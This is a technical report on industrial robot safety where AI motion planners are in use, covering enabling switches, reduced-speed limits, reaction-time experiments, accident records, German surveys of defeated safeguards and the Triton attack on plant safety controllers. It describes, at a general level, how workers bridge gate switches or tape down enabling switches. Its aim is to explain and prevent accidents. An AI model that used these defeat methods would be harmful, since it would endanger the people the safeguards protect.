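The 2025 edition ends the exemption. Universal Robots says every new robot must have an enabling device with its teach pendant, and that its newly certified products will not work with the older pendant. It plans to obtain certification by January 2027. Existing robots can keep the old pendant, so the claim will remain relevant in factories for years. ISO's list for integrators marks the enabling function as "conditional". That is compatible with the requirement if the robot must support the device but not every task in the cell requires it.

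A planner makes the exemption harder to justify because it can change the application that the integrator validated. If it chooses its own objects, it might pick up a screwdriver when the risk assessment covered only foam blocks. An enabling device would let a technician stop that movement during teaching. For automatic operation, the integrator would have to restrict which objects the planner may pick up, or set the limits for the most dangerous object it could pick up.

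## Enabling devices, reduced speed and the experiments on human reaction

An enabling device protects a technician only if the technician's hand reacts when the arm moves unexpectedly. The 250 mm/s limit in T1 depends on the related assumption that the technician has enough time to react. Researchers have run only a few small experiments on people's reactions to robots, and some measured something different from what a technician does with an enabling device.

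### How the three-position switch works

The enabling device on a teach pendant is usually a spring-loaded lever or button under the fingers. When the technician presses it lightly to the middle position, its contacts close and the controller permits motion. Letting go or squeezing past the middle position opens the contacts and stops the robot. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a guide from a Japanese maker of these switches, explains that both actions must stop the robot because a startled person may either let go or grip more tightly, and nobody can predict which.

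When a clenched hand relaxes, the lever passes back through the middle position. If the contacts closed there, the robot could start moving again while the technician was still recovering from the shock. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore does not allow the switch to enable motion again on the way back, according to the extract in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*. The technician has to release the lever completely before pressing it to the middle again. Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues, in *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety*, describe the purpose as keeping the robot still until somebody has confirmed that it is safe to continue.

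The switch may have to enforce this rule mechanically. Pro-face's *Enabling Switch*, a manual page for a handheld control terminal, lists two contacts that are both on in the middle position and both off when the user releases the switch or squeezes it firmly. A controller cannot tell from these two signals alone whether the user has released the switch or squeezed it, so it relies on the mechanism to keep the contacts open until the lever has returned to its released position.

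The two contacts form separate channels, which the controller compares as it does a mode selector's channels. If one contact sticks closed, the other still opens when the technician lets go, and the robot stops. A sensible controller permits motion only while both channels are on, so Universal Robots' one-second tolerance delays the fault message but not the stop.

A short circuit between the two wires could make both channels appear to be on, so DGUV requires protection against this inside the pendant's cable. It also calls for safety-rated equipment, rather than an ordinary network, to process the signals. Comparing the channels reveals only electrical faults. The same lever moves both contacts, so if it jams or somebody tapes it down, the channels still match and the comparison doesn't detect the problem.

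Universal Robots requires the user to release the enabling switch and press it again after a change to manual mode. This detects a switch that was taped down before the change, but not one taped down later.

Kamatani and colleagues describe the enabling device as stopping the machine through a person's unconscious reaction, and the emergency stop on the same pendant as a way for someone who has recognized a danger to stop it deliberately. This distinction matters for the experiments because pressing a button is a deliberate response.

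### Why three positions replaced two

Older robots often have a two-position switch, which is on while the technician presses it and off when they let go. Kamatani and colleagues compare this design with the three-position switch when the person holding it is startled. Both switches stop the robot if the person lets go. If the person clenches, the two-position switch lets the robot keep moving, and the arm can injure or kill them. Someone the arm has already caught may be especially likely to clench.

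In 1999 the American standard ANSI/RIA R15.06 made three-position switches mandatory on teach pendants. ISO 10218-1 adopted the requirement in 2006, according to Kamatani and colleagues. DGUV states that manufacturers may fit only three-position switches to industrial robots built since February 2007.

Robots from before that date may keep their two-position switches, and DGUV knows of no European rules for retrofitting them. It tells companies to decide based on risk, unless they already have an internal rule on retrofitting because of past accidents or a wish for consistent equipment. Consistency is a good reason, since a technician who works with both types might clench a two-position switch and expect the arm to stop. A factory that connects an AI planner to an old robot should check which type of switch the robot has.

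DGUV says a two-position device can be more comfortable to hold for a long time, because the technician does not have to keep the lever at a particular pressure point. In very confined spaces, DGUV still prefers three-position devices.

### Grip force and hand size

Comfort affects safety because a technician may hold the switch for hours, and their grip can gradually loosen or tighten as they concentrate on the work. Kamatani and colleagues conclude that holding the switch in the middle position should take little force and squeezing past it should take clearly more. If the difference is too small, the technician keeps stopping the robot by accident.

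The standard for these switches, IEC 60947-5-8, requires the force needed to squeeze the switch past its middle position to be at least twice the forces in that position. IDEC's three grip switches, hand-held units for people who do not need a full pendant, exceed this ratio.

| Grip switch | Force to hold the middle position | Force to squeeze past it | Circumference of the grip |
|---|---|---|---|
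| HE1G | About 12 N | About 46 N | 145 mm |
| HE1G-L | About 4 N | About 30 N | 145 mm |
| HE2G | About 3 N | About 27 N | 135 mm |

Even 46 N is only about the weight of 4.7 kg, a force most adults can exert by squeezing with one hand. But in the Japanese statistics that Kamatani and colleagues use, men's average grip is about 17 kg stronger than women's, and hand length varies by 35 to 40 mm among people of the same sex.

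Kamatani and colleagues asked 42 people of different ages to rank the three switches on how easy they were to hold, how easy it was to stay in the middle position, and how well the extra force needed to squeeze past it suited them. The stiffest switch was a slightly better fit for people with hands longer than 190 mm. People with hands between 170 and 190 mm did best with the lighter version of the same grip, and those with smaller hands did best with the narrow switch. People with the longest hands liked the lighter version less than those with mid-sized hands did, perhaps because a strong hand squeezes past the middle position by accident.

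This is useful evidence about comfort from a company that sells all three switches. It does not show how the switches perform in an emergency, because the study recorded participants' opinions, not their reactions when startled. Users should at least be less tempted to tape down a switch that suits them, a practice that appears in the accident records discussed later.

### Whether startled people let go or squeeze

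The three-position design assumes that a frightened person will either let go of the switch or squeeze it harder. IDEC gives no figures for how often each reaction occurs, and Kamatani and colleagues illustrate both without counting them. The proportion would matter for a two-position switch, which stops the robot only when released. It hardly matters for the three-position design, because the third position adds little cost and both reactions stop the robot.

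The more serious question is how often people neither release the switch nor squeeze it fully. Somebody who freezes or has not noticed the movement holds the switch in the middle position, and the arm keeps moving.

*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision* reports a test with nine male volunteers aged 20 to 30, none of whom worked in robot programming or maintenance. They faced a General Electric P-50 robot that moved at several slow speeds. Sometimes the arm continued past the point where they expected it to stop, and they had to press a button to halt it. The experimenters measured how far the arm overran that point and how often a volunteer failed to respond.

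Counting the missed movements was a good decision, because an average reaction time describes only the people who reacted, and a technician who misses the movement is in more danger than one who reacts slowly. However, the volunteers pressed a button, so the experiment represents an emergency stop better than an enabling device. A technician already holding the enabling device does not have to reach for anything, but still has to notice that the arm is moving.

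### What delays the reaction

*A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989) examined what makes people slow to notice such a motion. Five students and four industrial workers each worked on a task while monitoring a robot, and Beauchamp measured how far the arm moved before the participant detected an unexpected motion and responded. Beauchamp varied the robot's speed, task difficulty, lighting, noise, the contrast between the arm and its background, and whether the motion began in the centre or at the edge of the participant's vision.

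The arm travelled further when it moved faster, when the task was harder, and when the motion began at the edge of the participant's vision. Poor lighting of 10 lux, roughly the level of a dim corridor, also lengthened the distance, but above 100 lux more light made no difference. Low light and low contrast appeared to matter more when the robot moved faster.

An integrator can easily apply these results by lighting the cell to at least 100 lux and choosing a background against which the arm stands out. The effect of the task is harder to remove, since teaching demands attention. A technician aligning a gripper with a small part is looking at the gripper, so if an elbow joint starts moving beside their head, they see it only at the edge of their vision.

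Japan's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health has tested the three-position switch. In *製造現場におけるIoTを活用した安全管理システムに関する研究*, a report on networked safety management in factories, Umezaki, Shimizu and colleagues (2020) tentatively conclude that people may respond quickly if they know when a dangerous event will happen. Even if they do not know when, they may respond faster if they know what kind of event to expect. The institute says it had too few participants and needs more data. *研究成果の刊行に関する一覧表*, the project's list of publications, includes two 2019 conference posters on the switch, so the results have probably had little outside scrutiny.

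If the Japanese findings hold, a planner could slow a technician's reaction even when the robot has no fault. A technician who tests a fixed program soon learns where the arm goes next and can recognize a wrong movement early. When a planner composes a new sequence each time, the technician doesn't know what the next movement will be or when it will begin. Showing the next movement on the pendant before the technician starts it could restore some of that knowledge. Nobody appears to have measured how much this would help a technician using an enabling device.

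### Where 250 mm/s came from

The speed limit is older than the rule on three-position switches. In 1989 Beauchamp already referred to 25 cm/s as the speed that the American standards institute ANSI recommended, so the experiment tested an existing figure and was not its source. ANSI may have chosen the figure because it is very close to ten inches per second, a round number in the units its committee was used to, but that is a guess.

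Beauchamp considered 25 cm/s too fast for some robots. Beauchamp derived a statistical model from the measurements, assuming that nobody would come closer to the arm than 20 to 30 cm, the distance of clear vision, and concluded that 17 cm/s gave a greater margin for avoiding contact. The thesis recommends 17 cm/s as the maximum for work near a robot without a dead-man switch, an older term for a control that stops the machine when released.

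The earlier formula for how far the arm travels before it stops can also be turned round to give the time a person has to react:

available time = distance ÷ speed − ½ × stopping time

The table uses this formula with the same illustrative stopping time as before, 0.3 seconds. The available time covers noticing the movement, operating the switch and any controller delay.

| Distance from the arm | Time available at 250 mm/s | Time available at 170 mm/s |
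|---|---|---|
| 200 mm | 0.65 s | 1.03 s |
| 300 mm | 1.05 s | 1.61 s |
| 500 mm | 1.85 s | 2.79 s |

With the 0.6-second reaction time from the earlier example, a technician 20 cm away could just avoid contact at 250 mm/s. Beauchamp's preference for a lower speed suggests that reactions in the experiment often took longer. If the 17 cm/s limit was meant to keep the arm's travel within 20 to 30 cm, the model must have included delays of roughly 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. These delays are inferred from the recommendation, not measured, but they make 0.6 seconds look optimistic for somebody absorbed in a task.

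An enabling device should shorten the delay, since the technician's hand is already on it, but not the time it takes to notice the movement, which varies with lighting, task and direction of gaze. On this evidence, 250 mm/s with an enabling device looks reasonable at KUKA's guide distance of 50 cm. At 20 cm it leaves little margin, and a technician who has to work that close should set a lower speed. Beauchamp's closest distance is also an assumption about where people hold their eyes, and their hands are often much closer to the gripper.

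The experiments described here therefore give some support for 250 mm/s as an upper limit, but none identifies it as the threshold below which people are safe. DGUV's advice to use lower speeds where the robot could crush or shear something fits the evidence better than treating 250 mm/s as safe everywhere.

### How people judge a moving robot

More recent studies have examined how people feel about a robot and how they move around it. *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues, 2025) examined how a robot's approach speed, the distance at which it stopped and the apparent danger of the object it handed over relate to each other. It is a substantial study of perceived safety, with 48 participants, more than five times as many as Beauchamp's. But a robot moving at a speed that feels safe may still be too fast to avoid, particularly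 for somebody who trusts it and has stopped watching it.

*Characteristics and Individual Differences of Human Actions for Avoiding Harm to Eyes from a Robot* (Hattori, Yamada and colleagues, 2014) examines how people in close contact with a robot protect their eyes. A person can do this by moving their head, without stopping the robot. An enabling device adds protection only if the hand reacts as well, and somebody who jerks backwards could collide with something else in the cell.

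The Japanese institute also looked at whether experience changes how people judge danger. Twelve men carried a box across a test area as quickly as they could while staying at least two metres from a robotic floor cleaner in the middle. Three had experience handling loads with cranes. The cleaner either stood still or moved at random, and in half the conditions it projected a green laser circle marking the edge of the danger zone. Each man crossed the area 20 times.

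Without the circle, the inexperienced men crossed faster than the experienced ones, contrary to what the institute had expected. With the circle, the two groups took about the same time. Umezaki and colleagues suggest that the experienced men took more care to avoid a boundary they could not see. Only three experienced men took part, so the difference might reflect those individuals rather than their experience, and a floor cleaner is a poor substitute for an industrial arm. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that students and other newcomers behave like trained technicians. It also suggests that people judge a danger zone more consistently when they can see it, so a robot cell could show the space that the planner's next movement will occupy.

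### What small samples leave open

Nine participants are enough to show a large effect, such as that of speed on how far the arm overruns. They are too few to show that almost everyone can stop a robot in time. Suppose that all nine had succeeded. The result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 28% in the wider population. The upper limit follows from

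p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of people and none of them fails. With 48 people, the limit would be about 6%. To show that fewer than one person in a hundred fails, an experimenter would need about 300 people without a single failure. Repeating the test many times with each person gives a better estimate of that person's reactions but says little about how other people differ.

Safety engineers hold the enabling switch and its circuits to a far stricter standard than the person using them. The required performance level, PL d, allows very few dangerous failures over many years of operation. Nobody has comparable figures for the person, who is probably less reliable.

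People are also more alert in the laboratory than at work. Participants in an experiment on unexpected robot motion know that the robot will eventually do something unexpected, and if the Japanese findings are right, knowing this makes them react faster. A technician whose robot has behaved correctly for five years has no such warning, so the measured distances are more likely to be too short than too long.

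The age of the robots also makes the results uncertain, though it is less clear in which direction. A modern arm may accelerate and brake differently from a P-50, and its shape and sound may make it easier or harder to notice. Repeating the older experiments on a current robot, with trained technicians holding a real enabling device and a planner choosing the movements, would be the sensible way to close these gaps.

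### What a wireless pendant adds

A cable carries the switch's two channels to the controller and also ties the pendant to one robot. A wireless pendant sends the switch's state in radio messages instead. The controller must treat a missing message as a released switch, because otherwise a lost connection would leave the last permission in force.

A wireless enabling device also needs a time limit after which the robot stops if no message has arrived. If the connection fails just as the technician lets go of the device, the arm keeps moving until that limit is reached. At 250 mm/s, a limit of half a second would add 125 mm to the arm's travel. A shorter limit reduces this distance but causes more unwanted stops when the radio signal is poor.

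A technician could also pick up the wrong pendant if it has no cable. If it belongs to the next robot, letting go of its enabling device won't stop the arm beside them. Clear labels on the pendant and the robot help, as does a lamp that shows whether the switch is active, which IDEC offers on one of its grip switches. The technician can also test the pairing before entering the cell by starting a slow movement from outside and checking that the arm stops when they let go.

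DGUV requires a wireless pendant to have a fully effective emergency stop in the usual red and yellow. It reports that some pendants in use have grey emergency stops, which ISO 10218-1 does not permit. An emergency stop that looks normal but has no connection is also dangerous, because somebody may rely on it. DGUV therefore wants companies to store unplugged pendants where nobody can press their emergency stops by mistake.

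### What the signal from a held switch establishes

When both channels are on, this indicates that something is holding the lever in its middle position. A planner on the network cannot press the lever, so it cannot produce this signal as long as the switch connects directly to safety-rated equipment. In T1, the planner's commands therefore cannot move the arm unless something is also physically holding the lever.

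Umezaki and colleagues provide a simple way to describe what the signal leaves out. They represent permission to run a machine as

W(t) = I(t) AND S_C(t)

I(t) is 1 when there is a command to run, S_C(t) is 1 when a protective device signals that people are safe, and W(t) is 1 when the machine may run. If S(t) is 1 when people really are safe, the protective device must satisfy

S(t) ≥ S_C(t)

at every moment. It may wrongly signal danger, which only stops the machine without need. It must never signal safety while somebody is in danger.

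An enabling device cannot meet this condition by itself, because it detects the position of a lever, not whether anyone is safe. The controller receives the same signal in each of the following situations.

| Situation in T1 | Signal | Who can stop the arm with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The technician holds the switch and watches the arm | On | The technician, after a normal reaction |
| The technician holds the switch and reads a drawing | On | The technician, once they notice the movement |
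| Tape holds the lever | On | Nobody, until somebody removes the tape or squeezes the lever fully |
| A colleague outside the fence holds the pendant | On | The colleague, if they can see the danger |
| A second person stands in the cell without a switch | On | The technician, if they are watching the second person |

Attention is the hardest of these to establish because it can lapse within seconds. Umezaki and colleagues point out that a safety signal is valid only for a limited time. Leaving aside a small safety margin, it stays valid for at most the time until harm could occur, minus the time needed to recognize the danger and avoid it. If the arm is 50 cm away and could start moving at 250 mm/s, harm could occur after two seconds. If the technician needs 0.6 seconds to recognize the danger and react, and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a glance at the arm remains valid for about 1.1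 seconds. The technician would have to look again before then, but the switch stays on even if they don't.

The switch does not identify its user either. IDEC offers a grip switch with a key switch, so the enabling function works only after someone turns a key that the employer controls. This restricts who can activate the device, but once the key has been turned, anyone can pick up the grip switch and hold the lever.

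DGUV suggests additional enabling switches for other people in the cell and wants manufacturers to provide connections for these switches from the start. The controller should then permit motion only while everyone is holding their own switch. Some robots limit the number of switches. Universal Robots, for example, supports only one external enabling device in addition to the switch on the pendant. If three people have to enter the cell of such a robot, at least one would have no switch, and it would be safer to teach the robot with fewer people inside.

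An integrator can make the signal more informative by requiring the technician to release the switch and press it again before each new sequence from the planner. Work would then stop if the switch were taped down, and each sequence would begin only when someone was there to press it. The technician could still be looking elsewhere, and would press the switch out of habit if asked too often, so it would make sense to require this once per sequence rather than before every small movement.

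## Accidents in manual modes and surveys of defeated safeguards

Studies from several countries suggest that robots mostly injure people who are clearing a jam, repairing the machine or setting it up. Accident statistics usually sort cases by task and type of injury, so it is much harder to find out whether the injured person had selected a manual mode.

### What people were doing when a robot hurt them

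Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "laser guided". Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected South Korean injuries from government statistics and investigation reports.

The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association (2018) gives a yearly total for Japan in a manual for the labour ministry. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012), in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis and Questionnaire*, examined why people had entered the robot's working area. The German figures come from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) and cover all kinds of machines.

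| Country | Source | Period | Cases | Work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | Maintenance in at least 24 (58.5%) |
| South Korea | Lee and colleagues | 2009–2019 | 369 injuries | Operation 46%, maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11% |
| Japan | Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association | Around 2018 | About 30 accidents a year | Most often maintenance and inspection, according to Hoshi and colleagues |
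| Germany, all machines | Apfeld and colleagues | 1996–2000 | 676,690 non-fatal and 385 fatal accidents | Operating and controlling the machine 41% |

Lee and colleagues explain that the Korean accidents counted under operation happened during abnormal tasks, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. The share that happened during undisturbed production is therefore probably much smaller than the 46% reported for operation.

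The American figure for maintenance is a lower bound, because Layne could count maintenance only where the description of the death mentioned it. The recorded share of deaths involving maintenance rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so the later figure may simply be more accurate. The description gave the type of maintenance for 17 of the deaths, and 12 of those people were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. This is good evidence about interventions in a running cell but weak evidence about teaching.

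The fence keeps people out during production, so most of the time people spend within reach of an industrial robot is during other work, such as maintenance. A high share of deaths during maintenance therefore does not show that manual modes work badly. To compare the risk of two modes, a researcher would need to know how many hours people spend near the robot in each, which accident counts do not include.

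The records show that a machine can injure someone without malfunctioning. In 32 of the 41 American deaths, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Apfeld and colleagues attribute 60% of the German machine accidents to movements that were correct for the machine's function.

Unexpected robot movements were more common in older Japanese cases. *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a 1987 Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reported ten deaths in nine years. A ministry official said that six of the victims died when a robot moved unexpectedly, such as by turning left instead of right. One worker was repairing a robot's arm when it shot upward. These deaths resemble the stray command in T1, but the official's brief account does not establish whether the robots were faulty or the workers misjudged what the robots would do next.

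### Three deaths and the missing barriers

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and its state partners investigate some deaths in detail. Layne, of NIOSH, summarizes several of these investigations.

In 1984, a worker entered the cell of an automated die-casting system without shutting off the power, and the robot's arm struck him. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, which appears to describe the same death, adds that he had 15 years of die-casting experience and that the robot trapped him between its rear end and a steel safety bar.

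There was no working gate interlock to stop the robot when he entered. He had also not locked out the power, which means securing the supply in the off position so that nobody can restore it. The steel bar left him no room to move clear.

In a case Michigan investigators reported in 2002, a worker had climbed onto a robot to look for maintenance tools. The injection moulding machine then started a cycle automatically, and the robot struck the worker's head. Locking out the power would have prevented this. T1 should also have helped, provided nobody was holding the enabling device. Of the three deaths, this one most resembles the danger from a planner, because an automatic cycle moved the robot regardless of the person on it.

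In the third death, which Nebraska investigators reported in 1999, someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck a machine operator. There was no restart interlock or lockout, either of which would have kept the sensor signal alone from moving the platform.

Layne notes that in all these cases nobody had properly powered down or locked out the robot. The summaries do not give the operating mode or mention an enabling device. The robots seem to have been running automatically, so the deaths are evidence of the danger of entering without changing to another form of protection, not of a failure of T1. However, a technician could face the same danger if the robot changed from T1 to automatic mode unnoticed.

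Lockout is the best protection for tasks that do not need the robot to move, such as retrieving a tool, but it cannot be used during teaching, which needs powered motors.

### The German study of 2006

Lee and colleagues classify the direct cause of 237 of the 369 Korean accidents as unsafe behaviour, including access to dangerous places and "random operation by others". This classification does not explain why people behaved as they did. The German accident insurers asked why people engage in one kind of unsafe behaviour, defeating safeguards.

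Apfeld and colleagues define defeating as making a protective device ineffective, so that somebody uses the machine without the necessary protection or in a way its designer did not intend. Bridging the contacts of a gate switch is an example. The first of their two questionnaires asked 940 people, about 65% of them insurance inspectors or company safety specialists, for general estimates. The second recorded details of 202 defeated machines, mostly from inspectors' routine visits to metalworking companies.

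The 940 respondents estimated that almost 37% of protective devices were defeated permanently or temporarily. Safety specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third. The 37% is an average of opinions, although later articles often present it as a count of devices. Even so, people who inspect machines for a living are probably not wrong by a factor of ten.

The data on the 202 machines are firmer evidence of how and why people defeat safeguards. Most of the machines were machining centres, presses and computer-controlled milling machines and lathes, so the results apply to robots only by analogy. More than half (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so obsolete equipment does not explain the problem.

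Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average. In about three quarters of cases it needed no special effort, such as making or buying a tool. The most common methods were to bridge or remove a switch, or to insert a spare actuator, the part on the door that triggers the switch when the door closes. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the customer how to do it, and in ten they had supplied the means, such as a code or a key.

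About a quarter of the operators said defeating the safeguard made the work faster or more productive. Others wanted to see the process better, clear faults more efficiently or set up the machine more quickly. In just over 9% of cases, the process could not run unless the safeguard was defeated.

Operators also rated the danger from the defeated safeguard as low, at 2.53 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since somebody who has worked on such a machine many times without an accident comes to regard it as harmless. Companies tolerated the defeating of safeguards in almost 60% of cases, and about 14% of operators said that somebody expected it of them.

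Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near misses had occurred on the 202 machines. Apfeld and colleagues caution that defeated safeguards may not have caused all of them. The sample is also biased towards changes an inspector can see, such as a missing switch, over changes in software. On a robot, a change to a safety setting may leave no visible sign.

### The survey of 2020 to 2022

DGUV repeated the general part of the study online and reported the results in *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*. The 839 respondents estimated that people defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for certain tasks on 17.2%. DGUV considers the permanent cases especially dangerous because they also endanger people who do not know that the safeguard has been defeated.

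The fall from 37% to 27% may not reflect a real decline, although 57% of respondents believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years. The first figure refers to protective devices and the second to machines. The earlier study covered metalworking, whereas the later one covered all industries and recruited people at trade fairs and through social media. The later survey's estimate for woodworking and metalworking companies was 29.6%. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, still described the 2006 study as the only systematic investigation of the subject.

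Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), setting and adjustment (52%) and repair (51%), the tasks for which robots have manual modes. Movable guards, such as interlocked gates, were the most frequent target. Some 45% of respondents said that people defeat them often or constantly, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls.

More than half of the respondents knew of at least one case in which a supervisor had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Where supervisors had tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23% elsewhere, and they reported resulting accidents about twice as often (37% against 18%). These are correlations, and a company with badly designed machines might have both more defeated safeguards and more tolerant supervisors. Changing how supervisors respond is still an inexpensive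 first step for factories, because supervisors can act long before anyone replaces the machines.

### Machines without a suitable mode

Apfeld and colleagues found that 30 to 40% of the machines on which people had defeated a safeguard for automatic operation or setting offered no safe way to do the job. About 8% of operators asked for a new operating mode. DGUV likewise says that people have an incentive to defeat safeguards if the manufacturer provides no safe mode for a task, or if the available modes do not let them do it.

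KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) and Hofmann's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (2022) reach similar conclusions, but they add little independent support because KANBrief cites the 2006 study and Hofmann's article comes from the same insurers. The explanation is still plausible, since people have little reason to spend 12 minutes disabling a gate switch if a mode selector would let them do the same work.

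A planner's errors could give technicians a reason to defeat safeguards. Suppose a robot drops parts only at working speed, because the planner miscalculates how a heavy part swings in the gripper. The fault disappears in manual reduced-speed mode (T1) because the arm moves too slowly. Manual high-speed mode (T2) might reproduce it, but some robots lack that mode, and others require the gate to be closed in it. A technician who cannot see the gripper from outside may then bridge the gate switch and watch from inside while the robot runs in automatic mode. The integrator could remove the reason to do this by installing a camera at the gripper or a window with a view of it.

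People who defeat a safeguard for one task often leave it defeated. Apfeld and colleagues found that in 69% of cases nobody reversed the change for automatic operation, although 90% of the changes would have been quick to undo. On a robot, a bridged gate switch becomes dangerous after the return to automatic mode, because opening the gate no longer stops the arm.

### Fixed enabling switches and keys left in place

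Little direct evidence shows how often technicians tape down an enabling switch or wedge it in its middle position. The accident studies from the United States and South Korea do not report this as a separate cause, and DGUV's survey has no separate category for these switches. KUKA's explicit ban suggests that the manufacturer considers the practice likely. DGUV's robot guide also tells designers to expect people to lock a pushbutton in place for convenience, but that advice concerns a button that bypasses the emergency stop while somebody unplugs a pendant.

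If somebody tapes down the enabling switch in T1, a motion command alone is enough to move the arm. On robots where the switch is the only safety-rated protection, the technician then depends on software not designed to protect people.

Suppose a technician spends an hour beside the robot and holds the enabling switch for 15 minutes. A single stray command arrives at a random moment in that hour and lasts an instant. With a working switch, the command has a one in four chance of moving the arm, and the technician can stop the arm by letting go. If the switch is taped in the enabled position, the command always moves the arm and letting go has no effect.

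If a key is left in the mode selector, a colleague can select automatic mode, and then only the open gate and the pending reset keep the robot from starting. If somebody has also bridged the gate switch, the controller may not detect that the gate has been open, so it may not require a reset either. A key left in position also contributed to an attack on a petrochemical plant, which the next section describes.

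In each of these cases, a person has removed a protection before any software acts, so an ordinary command from the planner at the wrong moment may be enough to cause an accident.

A safety function that just meets the failure limit KEBA reported for the new robot standard has about a 0.4% chance of failing dangerously in a year of continuous operation. Respondents to DGUV's survey thought people had permanently defeated safeguards on 10% of machines. The two figures measure different things, and the second is an opinion about machines in general. But the gap is so large that an integrator probably improves safety more by making safeguards convenient than by choosing components with a slightly better rating.

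When DGUV asked what prevents people from defeating safeguards, 72% of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, which include controllers that recognize when a device has been defeated. A robot controller could, for example, stop the arm if the enabling switch has been on for much longer than anyone could comfortably hold it. This check would not detect a switch taped down a few minutes earlier, so it should supplement the requirement to release and press the switch again.

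### What the records leave out

From the descriptions of the 41 deaths, Layne recorded the type of robot, whether it was moving under its own power, and whether the description mentioned maintenance or a robot cell, but not the operating mode. A technician who died in T1 because a colleague pressed the enabling switch would therefore look the same in these data as one who died after walking into a running cell. Similarly, the German insurers' statistics have no code for defeated safeguards.

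Some deaths are probably missing from these counts. The American injury codes had no separate category for robots, so Layne had to search by keyword and expects to have missed some cases. The Korean total covers only accidents reported to the authorities.

Near misses are the largest gap in the records, because they would reveal the most about unwanted mode changes but are the least likely events to be recorded. If a controller changes to automatic mode while a technician is inside and the open gate keeps the robot from moving, nobody is hurt and no accident report follows. In DGUV's survey, 27% of respondents knew of a near miss from a defeated safeguard and 26% knew of an accident. Near misses normally far outnumber accidents, so the similar percentages suggest that people forget most near misses or never hear about them.

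Few of these accidents, if any, can have involved an AI planner. Layne's data end in 2017 and mostly concern traditional industrial robots, the Korean data end in 2019, and hardly any factories used planners at the time. The lack of such cases is therefore not evidence that planners are safe. Even today, a case would be difficult to recognize if the only description was that the robot moved unexpectedly during maintenance. To make future cases recognizable, the controller's event log would have to store the active mode, the source of the last mode request and motion command, and the state of the gate and enabling switch. Investigators would also have to copy the log before anyone restarted the robot.

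## Attacks on safety controllers and tests of AI planners

In 2017, attackers installed malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A key switch on the controllers could have blocked it, but the switch was in the wrong position. The attack, usually called Triton after the software, is useful evidence about hardware selectors because it tested one on real safety-rated equipment.

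### How the attack unfolded

A petrochemical plant has ordinary controllers that run the process and separate safety controllers that stop it if, for example, the pressure becomes dangerous. A robot similarly separates its ordinary control program from its safety-rated part. The plant used Triconex safety controllers from Schneider Electric. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, each controller has three processor modules that run the same program and vote on the result. If one module disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service.

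*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attackers were in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. The plant had not properly separated its safety network from the others. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers used the Triton malware in June and again in August 2017. Several controllers then detected an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically.

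Andy Kling, Schneider Electric's director of cybersecurity, said of the shutdown in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017) that the system had responded appropriately when it found a mismatch. But the FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malicious software. If a better version had given all three modules the same altered program, a comparison between them would probably have found nothing. Comparing the two channels of a robot's mode selector would likewise probably miss a change made identically to both.

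The plant also took time to recognize the attack. Jeffries and colleagues report that its main support for the safety system did not at first diagnose the failures as a cybersecurity problem, and that the plant called in specialists only after repeated failures. A technician who finds a robot in an unexpected mode might likewise blame a loose wire or a colleague.

### What the key would have prevented

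According to Dragos, the key switch was in the program position while the plant was operating, and nobody could have made arbitrary changes to the controller's logic in the run position. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, also reported in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) that nobody can program the controller while the key is in the run or remote position. Its later advisory, *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), confirms that the attackers needed the program position to install their software.

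The sources disagree about whether the controller itself had weaknesses. In December 2017, Dragos and Schneider Electric said that the attack used no inherent vulnerability in the product, and Kling blamed the customer for not following the security guidelines. ICS-CERT later listed two flaws in the controller's built-in software, which ICS-CERT's parent organization and Schneider Electric had found while investigating the attack. The later account is more reliable because it draws on a longer investigation. It does not change the conclusion about the key, because the attackers had to get their software onto the controller before they could use the flaws.

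The key could only have helped before the malicious software was installed. ICS-CERT found that once the software was on the controller, it worked in any key position, so turning the key back to run would not have shut the attackers out. A key switch sends a signal that software has to act on, and anyone who has altered that software may be able to bypass the switch. The same should be true of a robot's mode selector, which protects a technician only while the safety-rated software that reads it is intact.

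The need for reprogramming may explain how a key ends up in the program position. ICS-CERT notes that plants have to reprogram their safety systems from time to time, so they can rarely leave the key in the run position permanently. The plant kept producing with the key in the program position, so an operator watching only production would have had no reason to turn it back.

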